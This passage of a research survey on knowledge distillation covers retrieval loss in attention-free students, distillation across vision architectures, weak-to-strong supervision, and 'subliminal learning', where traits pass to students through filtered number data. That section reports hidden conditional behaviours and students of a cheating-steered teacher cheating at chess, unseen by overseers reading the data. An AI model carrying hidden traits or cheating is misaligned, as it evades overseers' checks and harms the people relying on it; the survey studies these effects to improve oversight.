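| 512 | 103.0% | 98.2% | 99.4 |

Ten attention heads, 2 percent of the total, restore most of the retrieval score the student had lost. The student in the last row serves as a control because it is distilled too but keeps the teacher's architecture. It loses only 1.8 percent of the retrieval score, whereas the student without attention loses 50.8 percent, so nearly all of the loss comes from removing attention rather than from the training. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results, retaining 52.1 percent of the score with no heads, 96.4 percent with ten, and 99.3 percent with all 336.

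The choice of heads matters more than their number. Students that kept all the heads in four evenly spaced layers, 128 in total, scored from 89.3 to 98.3 percent on the retrieval-heavy tasks, depending on which four layers they kept.

With the retrieval heads in place, the rest of the model can work with less memory. Bick and colleagues kept 20 heads and cut the state size from 64 to 8, which lowered the retrieval figure from 95.8 to 90.0 percent. At a state size of 4, it fell to 81.0 percent. They report that their hybrid needs 11 megabytes at 4,096 tokens, compared with 36 for a student that keeps a quarter of its attention layers. But the 11 megabytes assume a state size of 8, so the student with the full memory saving is not the one that reached 95.8 percent.

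*Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split between tasks at the level of whole layers. Scores on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, rose steadily with the number of attention layers kept, while commonsense scores were close to the teacher's with only one attention layer.

Li and colleagues chose which layers would keep attention by starting from a student with none, restoring it one layer at a time and training briefly. They ranked the layers in two ways and found that hidden states were a poor guide to which ones the student needed. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.42 on RULER when it kept attention in the quarter of layers that brought its hidden states closest to the teacher's, and 0.75 when it kept attention in the quarter that brought its next-token probabilities closest.

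### Full retrieval with a quarter of the attention

Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (OPAL) that the usual training text also limits what students learn, because it contains none of the student's own mistakes. In a recurrent model, each mistake enters the state as well as the text, and can affect every later prediction from there. After matching hidden states and then outputs on fixed text, OPAL therefore adds on-policy distillation by reverse KL, with the original transformer as the teacher. The maximum length of the student's answers starts at 512 tokens and doubles whenever the divergence stops improving, up to 32,000 tokens.

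In the retrieval test, a model must return one or more of the code numbers hidden among thousands of filler sentences, in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each figure in the table is the student's score as a percentage of its own teacher's score.

| Student | Attention kept | Retrieval | Mathematical reasoning | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | None | 0.1% | 21.6% | 97.3% |
| Llamba-3B | None | 0.8% | 47.0% | 99.6% |
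| HypeNet-5B | Some layers | 58.0% | 10.9% | 94.4% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Some layers | 68.0% | 59.9% | 96.8% |
| OPAL, Qwen3-4B | 9 of 36 layers | 100.0% | 83.4% | 86.9% |
| OPAL, MiMo-7B | 9 of 36 layers | 100.7% | 93.4% | 93.7% |

Each OPAL student keeps every fourth attention layer, and those nine layers still store every token. Counting one head per layer at 32,768 tokens, the nine attention caches hold about 75 million numbers and the 27 recurrent states hold about 440,000. The caches therefore hold more than 99 percent of the student's stored numbers, and its memory use falls by a factor of about four, not 512. Full retrieval in these students therefore doesn't show that a fixed-size state can retrieve.

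The 100 percent average hides a loss. At the longest length, the MiMo student scored 83.8 when it had to pick one number out of several, down from its teacher's 92.8. The average doesn't show this drop because the student beat its teacher, 100 to 76.2, when it had to return several numbers.

A student that beats its teacher has probably learned something from practice, and Raje and colleagues included artificial retrieval exercises of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens in the on-policy stage. Practice on the test task also mattered for an earlier method, LoLCATs. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), a student made with LoLCATs failed to retrieve a passkey from 8,000 tokens unless its conversion had used that task.

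### Architecture, capacity or training

For students with no attention, the architecture is the main cause of the retrieval loss. Bick and colleagues' control is the most direct evidence for this. More training can't fully repair the loss because a fixed state can store only a limited amount. A recurrent layer also has to filter a long text before the question makes clear which part is needed, so it can lose a code number that would easily fit in the state.

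The loss comes from the student's lack of memory for the text, not from a lack of parameters. OPAL's Qwen student has 4.55 billion parameters, more than its teacher's 4.02 billion, because the new layers add some.

Training makes a large difference for hybrids. HypeNet-5B and OPAL's Qwen student come from the same teacher and score 58 and 100 percent respectively on retrieval, though this comparison mixes differences in design, training length and retrieval practice. In a cleaner control, Raje and colleagues continued training one hybrid for 400 million tokens in three ways and tested it on mathematics, including two editions of the AIME competition.

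| Who wrote the training text | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 87.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| The teacher | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Fixed dataset | 78.1 | 17.1 | 15.8 |

With the architecture held constant, learning from its own text nearly doubled the student's competition scores. Retrieval had no matching control, so it remains unclear whether on-policy feedback, retrieval practice or simply more training restored it. The new layers' initial values also matter. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set them using statistics of the teacher's attention and reached the same level of recovery with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens.

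The recovery may also depend on text length. The student in *Anchor* (2026), which keeps attention in a quarter of its layers, beat its teacher on RULER at 4,000 tokens (98.3 to 92.3) and at 8,000, but scored below it at 16,000 (82.9 to 85.7). OPAL doesn't test texts longer than those it trained on.

Some apparent losses of knowledge could be retrieval losses as well. OPAL's Qwen student fell from 70.1 to 57.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and Llamba-3B fell from 60.7 to 50.1 while its average on the commonsense tests barely changed. To answer with a letter, a model has to look back to find the letter that goes with its answer. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) tested a converted model with 0.6 billion parameters by rearranging the options in four ways. The student had lost the link between what it knew and the option labels, and its errors didn't fit a uniform loss of knowledge.

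### Comparing features in vision models

Researchers met a similar problem earlier with image classifiers. A *convolutional network* combines neighbouring pixels, and each successive layer draws on a larger area of the image. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and lets every patch attend to every other from the first layer. An *MLP network* such as MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but mixes them with fixed learned weights. All three can output probabilities for the same classes, but their internal features may differ in number and meaning, so comparing those features coordinate by coordinate makes no sense.

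*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares how two networks relate images to one another. Put one network's features for n images into the n rows of a matrix X, and the other's into Y. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables of the similarity between every pair of images, and

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √( tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH) ).

The matrix H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The result is 1 when the two centred tables are identical up to scale and 0 when they have nothing in common. Rotating all of a network's features or multiplying them by a constant does not change the result.

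For example, the inputs might be a cat by day, a cat at night, a car by day and a car at night. One network has a single feature, +1 for cats and −1 for cars. A second network that encodes only day and night has a CKA of 0 with the first. A third that encodes both distinctions equally strongly has a CKA of about 0.71 with the first, although it encodes everything the first does. A moderate CKA can therefore mean only that one network encodes extra distinctions.

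*One-for-All* (Hao, Guo et al., 2023) measured CKA between the layers of a convolutional network, a vision transformer and an MLP network. Networks of the same type had similar features at similar depths, but the patterns were very different across types. The convolutional network's features resembled only those in the shallower layers of the other two.

### Why copying features can fail

FitNet, the standard method for copying features, adds a learned layer that converts the student's features to the size of the teacher's, then minimizes the squared distance between them. If the teacher is a transformer, an early feature may depend on the whole image, while a convolutional student's features at the same depth depend only on a small area, and the conversion layer can't supply the missing information. Even where the student could match the teacher's features, doing so may leave less capacity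 for features that suit its own architecture.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. ConvNeXt and ResNet are convolutional, Swin is a transformer, and Mixer and ResMLP are MLP networks. The last column gives results for OFA-KD, Hao and colleagues' own method.

| Teacher and student | No teacher | Copying features | Matching outputs | OFA-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
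| ConvNeXt-T, Swin-P | 72.63 | 24.06 | 76.44 | 78.32 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ResMLP-S12 | 66.56 | 45.47 | 72.25 | 81.22 |
| Mixer-B/16, Swin-P | 72.63 | 75.20 | 75.93 | 78.93 |
| Swin-T, ResNet-18 | 74.01 | 78.87 | 78.74 | 80.54 |

In the first row, copying features reduced the student's accuracy by two thirds. The losses were concentrated in the pairs taught by ConvNeXt. Copying features lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points across all 12 pairs, but raised it by an average of 1.6 points when the three ConvNeXt pairs were excluded. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, ConvNeXt lowered a small transformer's accuracy from 72.17 to 70.45, while ResNet-50, another convolutional teacher, raised it to 75.84. So a difference in architecture type is not enough to predict failure. The CKA comparison doesn't establish the cause, because it didn't include ConvNeXt.

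### Moving the comparison to the outputs

OFA-KD attaches small classifiers to the student at four depths and trains each to match the teacher's final class probabilities, rather than comparing the two models' features directly. The classifiers are removed after training. Because both models can express their predictions as class probabilities, the student's intermediate layers can learn from the teacher while representing the image differently.

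On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.5 points over training without a teacher, compared with 3.2 points for matching the final outputs alone. On ImageNet, the gains were 2.2 and 1.6 points, respectively. Part of the improvement comes from a loss that gives extra weight to the correct class. In a separate test of a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet, adding the four classifiers raised accuracy from 70.62% to 71.34%.

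Projecting into class probabilities coarsens the supervision, because features that distinguish two images without affecting their predicted classes get no feedback. Some of that lost detail is useful. With ResNet-50 as the teacher and a small transformer as the student, OFA-KD reached 75.73 on ImageNet alone and 76.55 combined with feature copying. Hao and colleagues suggest that the convolutional teacher supplied local texture that the student tends to miss when it cuts images into patches. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Complementary Distillation*, also object to relying on outputs alone. Their method feeds the teacher's late features and the student's intermediate ones into a joint classifier, whose predictions the student learns from.

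Teacher and student outputs are not fully comparable even when the classes are the same. *HACD* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that transformer and MLP teachers put more of their probability on a single class than a convolutional teacher did. Of their five highest-ranked wrong classes, 14 to 16 percent belonged to the same broader category as the correct class, compared with 30 percent for the convolutional teacher. A student that matches these probabilities exactly also reproduces patterns that come from the teacher's architecture.

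Wang and Zhou instead train the student to arrange images relative to one another as the teacher does. For each image, the student's output must be closer to the teacher's output for that image than to the teacher's outputs for other images in the batch. Their method gained an average of 12.0 points on CIFAR-100, the most of any method they compared.

Much of that lead comes from other changes in training. For a ConvNeXt teacher and a small transformer student, the published score for ordinary output matching was 72.99. When Wang and Zhou reran it in their own set-up, it scored 81.21, well above the 75.76 published for OFA-KD. Their own method scored 82.50, which is 9.5 points above the published baseline but only 1.3 above the rerun. With a Swin teacher and a ResNet-18 student, however, the lead shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.3.

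## Traits that pass between models through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the student lost some of the teacher's feedback because the two models represented the task differently. When their representations are nearly the same, the student can also pick up traits from the teacher's data that nobody meant to pass on and no human reader can find there. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes this effect.

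### From a favourite animal to a list of numbers

The teacher in their main experiment is a language model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, telling it that it loves owls. The experimenters ask it to continue number sequences. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the sequence begins with 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on. The experimenters discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. After training, the student names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

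Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher model with a preference for cats. They also used another language model to remove sequences with possible allusions to cats, such as a 9 for nine lives, or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer code for letters. Training on 10,000 of the remaining sequences raised the share of answers in which the student model named the cat from 2.0 percent to 67.7 percent, averaged over six runs (95 percent interval 49 to 86).

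The effect is unreliable even when the teacher and student are the same model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a 2026 paper on recovering the teacher's prompt, two Llama 3 students hardly changed. Cloud and colleagues mostly found no transfer between different models. For example, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls*.

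Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer everyday instructions, and removed anything related to counting or spelling. Training another copy of the model on the remaining answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9 percent when trained on counting directly.

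### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for transfer between models that start with the same parameters. It is simplest if the student minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let both models start at θ₀, and let a small training step move the teacher to θ₀ + δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. One gradient step of size η then moves the student's parameters by

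Δ = η JᵀJδ,

and the overlap between the two models' movements is

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so a small step brings the student closer to the teacher, unless the teacher's outputs on these inputs haven't changed. The inputs can be unrelated to what the teacher learned.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two parameters, u and v, both zero. The model's liking for owls is u, and its output on number prompts is u + v. Training the teacher to like owls raises its u to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student trained only to match this output raises u and v equally and ends with 0.05 in each, so it acquires half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were built differently, so that its number output was v − u, matching the same 0.1 would lower its u to −0.05, and it would dislike owls.

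Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a small network with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. A student that began with the teacher's starting weights was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified more than half of a set of real digits correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

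The argument assumes that the teacher and student start with identical parameters and that the steps are small enough for J to stay nearly constant. It also assumes that the student learns from the teacher's full outputs, whereas in the owl experiment it learns from a filtered sample of them. The result concerns the direction of the student's movement, so it doesn't predict how strong the preference will become. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher with a system prompt, because the prompt changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its parameters, so δ is zero.

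The argument also doesn't show that transfer requires a shared start. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the argument, together with the failures of transfer between different models, suggested one might be necessary.

### The steering-vector account

In June 2026, Blank and colleagues proposed an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. It involves *steering vectors*, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The team computed a teacher vector, the average change that the cat prompt makes to the model's activations on number prompts, and a student vector, the average change that training makes. The two vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions as training went on. When a student was trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity between its vector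 and the teacher vector stayed at about 0.1.

They then added the student vector to the untrained model, which made it name cats much more often. Undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed over half of the effect. Removing the teacher vector while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers almost completely prevented transfer, while numbers from a model given the teacher vector but no cat prompt transmitted the preference.

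A vector for cats can affect numbers because adding it shifts all of the model's predictions. Some shifts are related to cats, while others are side effects that depend on the model's weights. Filtering removes the cat-related shifts, but a student with the same weights can still reproduce the side effects by learning the vector. Adding the teacher vector at a single position made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, closing 32 percent of the gap between the model without a prompt and the model with the cat prompt.

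The corresponding vector should have different side effects in a different model. Blank and colleagues tested this by training Qwen and OLMo students on numbers from each other's teachers. The table shows how often each student named the teacher's favourite animal, in percent.

| Animal | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, after OLMo's numbers | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, after Qwen's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
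| Cat | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Dog | 10.1 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Tiger | 8.4 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 6.2 |

They conclude that transfer between models doesn't occur. The results do rule out a gain close to the 66 points seen within one model. However, the comparison is with untrained models, and three of the six rates fell by between 45 and 69 percent, so training on numbers may make a model less likely to name these animals. That drop could hide a small transfer. A control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher would have shown whether it did.

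The account also seems incomplete for complex traits. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, and a student model partly acquired this skill from unrelated text. A steering vector optimized directly for the task explained 39 percent of the variation in the outputs, about the same as the student's 38 percent. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector explained only 11 percent, while the student still explained 29 percent.

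### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested more systematically whether models need a shared start, mostly using Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They compared versions with different starting weights, different orders of training data, or both. The published models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the team trained two new models. They also used OLMo models trained on different collections of text, and paired models of different sizes and architectures.

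In their number experiments, teachers trained on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the dog" wrote number sequences to train the students. The researchers then measured how likely each student was to complete such a sentence with its teacher's animal. Each pair of models had control students trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher. The table counts the runs that beat every control for the same pair. The last two columns cover only those runs, so they overstate the typical effect.

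| What differs between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain, points | Largest gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Nothing (OLMo) | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Starting weights and text collection (OLMo) | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
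| Size (Pythia, 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every condition had far more successful runs than chance would produce. With both starting weights and data order changed, 5,010 runs beat their controls. Randomly reassigning the control labels gave a count above 586 only 5 percent of the time. So none of the properties is necessary for transfer, though the same model was still by far the best student on average. Sharing only the starting weights strengthened transfer in Pythia but made no detectable difference in OLMo.

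Transfer also depended on the teacher. Among models at different stages of pretraining, the strength of transfer was close to the teacher's ability to transmit a preference multiplied by the student's ability to acquire it. This product explained 85 to 97 percent of the variation. The two abilities developed at different times, so a model could be a good teacher and a poor student. Weak transfer from a model to its own copy therefore doesn't imply that its data are harmless to other models.

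A second set of experiments used on-policy distillation with a teacher that favoured bears. The students wrote ordinary text, screened for mentions of bears, and were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on it. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more of the preference than it did from a teacher built from its own base model. Transfer again depended on which model was the teacher. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

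These results are weaker evidence of hidden signals than the number experiments, because the teacher's probabilities include those for the word "bear". Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared, while transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but not to zero. Most of the preference transferred between the two different models therefore seems to have passed through animal words that both represent, even though the text contained none.

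### Why earlier tests found little

A shared start may greatly strengthen transfer without being required for it, which would reconcile the number experiments with the earlier failures. Feng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a hundred times as many as Blank and colleagues used. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training, even though its tokenizer splits numbers differently from Qwen's. They ran each setting only once, but smaller runs with two random seeds showed the same gap.

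More data also produced transfer in other cases where it was thought to be impossible. With enough distinct sequences, Feng and colleagues obtained transfer when they updated all of a model's parameters, and when they used plain gradient descent without the usual adjustment of each parameter's step size. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in either case.

Tang and colleagues could also detect smaller effects because they measured exact probabilities, compared each student with a matched control and tried many training settings. They trained some Pythia students for 20 passes over the data, and transfer between different models was often strongest after training long enough to damage general language ability. The larger gains in the table may therefore not occur in practical distillation.

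The signal may also have been simpler in these small models. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the sequences with a random draw, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of a Pythia model, but 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. In earlier work on larger chat models, similar shuffling removed most of the transfer. A different model might pick up a change in how often certain numbers occur more easily than a pattern in their order, but these tests used the same model as teacher and student.

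### Checking training data by reading it

A human overseer who reads the number sequences can confirm that they don't mention cats, but that doesn't show what a student will learn from them. The same data can also affect one student much more than another, depending on how each is trained. When Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 sequences, it named cats 3 percent of the time if they updated all its parameters, and 87 percent if they trained only a very small set of added ones.

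More serious traits can pass this way too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained to match its probabilities on number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names or no name. A behavioural test without female names would have missed this behaviour. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher steered to cheat at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, up from 10.9 percent.

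Reading the data is more useful when they are prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions, and a language model removes answers that reveal the preference. The remaining data can influence models from other families, but they also contain faint clues. When the teacher favoured Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. A second judge rejected about half of those answers and 2 percent of the rest. When they made new data and filtered them with that judge, the effect in one setting shrank but persisted, with students naming Catholicism about half as often.

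Even an overseer who knows the teacher's prompt may test the student for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75 percent of their evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats in 42 percent of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39 percent, up from 8 percent before training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect also depended on the system prompt, and it weakened or disappeared when the prompt in testing differed from the one in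 training.

Other methods can find what reading the data misses. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* approximately recovers the teacher's prompt from the data, even when the data don't change the student. Amjith and colleagues instead project the changes that training made to the student's weights onto the vocabulary, to see which words the changes promote. This identified nearly every student's trait without access to the training data.

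## When differences between supervisor and learner help

A teacher can pass unintended traits to a student that represents the task in nearly the same way, so some difference between them can be useful. In some experiments, students learned more from teachers whose features or mistakes differed from their own. In others, a difference in representation made an accurate teacher no better than an inaccurate one.

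### Choosing examples for a student who sees them differently

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) separately varied a teacher's accuracy and its alignment with the student. The task uses a 6-by-6 grid of items, divided into classes by quadrant or by column. The teacher sees every label and reveals the label of the item nearest the centre of each class. The simulated student then gives each remaining item the label of the nearest revealed item.

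The experimenters misaligned the teacher and learner by swapping pairs of items in the teacher's grid, and computed alignment from the distances between the swapped items. They made the teacher less accurate by replacing some of its labels with wrong ones.

A smaller case shows why misalignment matters. Suppose a student sees six items in the order 1 to 6, where the first three belong to class A and the rest to class B. An aligned teacher reveals the labels of the middle item in each class, 2 and 5, and the student labels the other four correctly. A teacher that sees the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 reveals the labels of 1 and 4 instead, because those are the middle items in its order. Both labels are correct, but the student sees item 3 as closer to 4 than to 1, so it puts item 3 in class B.

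In the simulations, a well-aligned teacher that gave many wrong labels could outperform an accurate but misaligned one. The experimenters then had simulated teachers choose examples for 480 people, who saw either blank cells or a 7-by-7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 led to about the same accuracy as one with a 40 percent error rate and an alignment of 0.8.

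However, the errors in that comparison were simulated. Every participant saw correct labels, and the experimenters later changed the answer key to imitate a less accurate teacher. The direct evidence from people is therefore only about alignment, and it is weaker for classes arranged in columns, where many participants didn't go by the nearest example. For blank cells in columns, the correlation between alignment and accuracy across six teachers was 0.59, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

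A teacher can compensate for representing the task differently by modelling the student. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated teachers that tested 100 sets of examples on a model of each student and used the set with the best average result. With one student, this worked as well as full alignment. The benefit fell quickly as the class grew, because one set of examples had to suit students with different grids.

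Alignment also mattered less when students could choose among many teachers. In two simulated schools, students assigned by both alignment and accuracy scored 0.38 and 0.39 on average, compared with 0.37 and 0.39 when everyone went to the most accurate teacher. The best possible assignment would have given 0.43 and 0.49.

### Compatible reasoning in on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher gives feedback on it. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, argue that this feedback fails if the two models reason too differently, even when they share a tokenizer. They measure compatibility by listing each model's most likely next tokens at every position, usually the top 16, and computing the share that appears on both lists.

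The researchers' first comparison used a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters as the student and two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. One teacher was a base model they had trained with GRPO, and the other was Qwen's released version with thinking mode off. The GRPO teacher had more tokens in common with the student at the start and produced the better student. The student trained by the released version eventually reached a similar overlap with its teacher, but it still scored lower.

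In a second comparison, the student was R1-Distill-1.5B. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and training with it closed more than 80 percent of the gap between student and teacher. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the student's own family scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but the student did not improve with it. The student's overlap with JustRL-1.5B rose from about 72 to 91 percent during training, while its overlap with the larger teacher stagnated.

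Li and colleagues give two explanations for this failure that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, they contrast the larger teacher with JustRL, whose reasoning they consider compatible with the student's. In another, they argue that the larger teacher reasons like the student and has nothing new to teach it, because both learned from the same data. The second explanation has more support, because further reinforcement learning made the 7-billion-parameter model a much better teacher.

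They also reversed the roles and made JustRL the student. When its teacher was its own earlier version, JustRL lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter model as its teacher, although that model had scored slightly higher than JustRL. Distillation evidently transferred the teachers' way of reasoning regardless of how well they scored.

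The larger teacher's feedback did contain useful information. When a correct and an incorrect student answer are picked at random, the larger teacher gives the correct one a higher average score per token 75 percent of the time, and JustRL does so 73 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's corrections to individual tokens partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports that the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective. It links a teacher's effectiveness to how well its token-level feedback distinguishes correct from incorrect attempts, which a score for the whole answer may not show.

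Two changes made the models more compatible. Rewording the prompts to match JustRL's training format raised both overlap and accuracy. In the Qwen experiment, fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation also helped. The comparison student never saw those answers, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

A teacher and student can agree closely even when the student's answer is worthless. According to *Mismatch Matters* (2026), once a student starts repeating itself, the teacher may also predict more repetition, so the divergence between them is close to zero.

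### Students that surpass their teachers

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used small models to supervise large ones as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a strong model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

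recovered share = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled images with 56.6 percent accuracy. A classifier built on the features of a much stronger vision transformer reached 64.2 percent when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when it learned from correct ones. Learning from AlexNet's labels therefore closed 41.5 percent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy reached with correct labels (7.6 of 18.3 points).

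In the main experiments, student models from the GPT-4 family nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. They usually recovered only about 10 percent when learning to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to real oversight.

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge that the strong student already has and the weak labels bring out. But the student can also learn to predict the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. To discourage this, they added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, and students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

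### How a supervisor's errors average out

A student can also surpass its teacher when both have all the features the task requires. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's make. The teacher relies on the car's complicated design, and the student on its simple logo. If the teacher learned from a small set of noisy labels, it will misjudge certain designs. But these mistakes are almost unrelated to logos, so they act like random noise in the student's training labels and average out over many cars.

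Their analysis treats fine-tuning as linear regression. Let t and s be the number of independent directions in which the teacher's and student's relevant features vary, and let c measure how many of these directions they share. The teacher learns from n examples whose labels contain noise with variance σ², and then labels N new examples for the student. The part of each model's error that comes from the noise is

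teacher: σ²/(n − t − 1) · t

student: σ²/(n − t − 1) · ( c + (s/N) · (t − c) ).

In the shared directions, the student inherits the teacher's error no matter how many labels it receives. In the other directions, the error shrinks in proportion to s/N. The table applies the formulas to the dimensions in the paper's synthetic experiments, t = 200 and s = 100, and shows the student's noise error as a percentage of the teacher's.

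| Labels from the teacher | 10 shared directions | 90 shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.5% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 45.0% |

The formulas are exact if all the features are jointly Gaussian, meaning every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Dong and colleagues prove a similar upper bound, up to a constant factor, for a wider class of distributions without heavy tails. They also assume noise accounts for most of the error. If the teacher lacks features that the task requires, more labels won't average out the resulting mistakes.

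The synthetic experiments matched the formulas. With 10 shared directions and enough labels, the student beat both its teacher and a copy of itself trained directly on the n noisy examples. With 90 shared directions, it beat only the teacher. When the researchers reduced the noise until it no longer dominated, the student could fail to beat even the teacher.

They then tested pretrained image models on estimating people's ages from photographs, and students tended to recover more of the gap when the measured overlap was a smaller share of the teacher's dimensions. But the overlap measurement is doubtful. The models' feature vectors have different lengths, so the researchers applied a random rotation before comparing them, which destroys any correspondence between particular features. The overlap was 86 to 87 percent of the teacher's dimensions for both teachers with 512 features and 58 percent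 for all three with 2,048, so it seems to reflect the length of the vectors rather than which features the models share.

Better evidence from real data comes from experiments that added noise to the training labels. With the added noise, students recovered a larger share of the gap on the age task, on coloured digits and on film reviews, as one would expect if they were averaging out noise. Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can also surpass its teacher by correcting for the teacher's overfitting, or by combining easy features learned from the teacher with harder ones from its own pretraining.

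### Models that make the same mistakes

Comparing models' answers avoids the problem of matching their internal features. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 / 3, or about 65 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 75 percent, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

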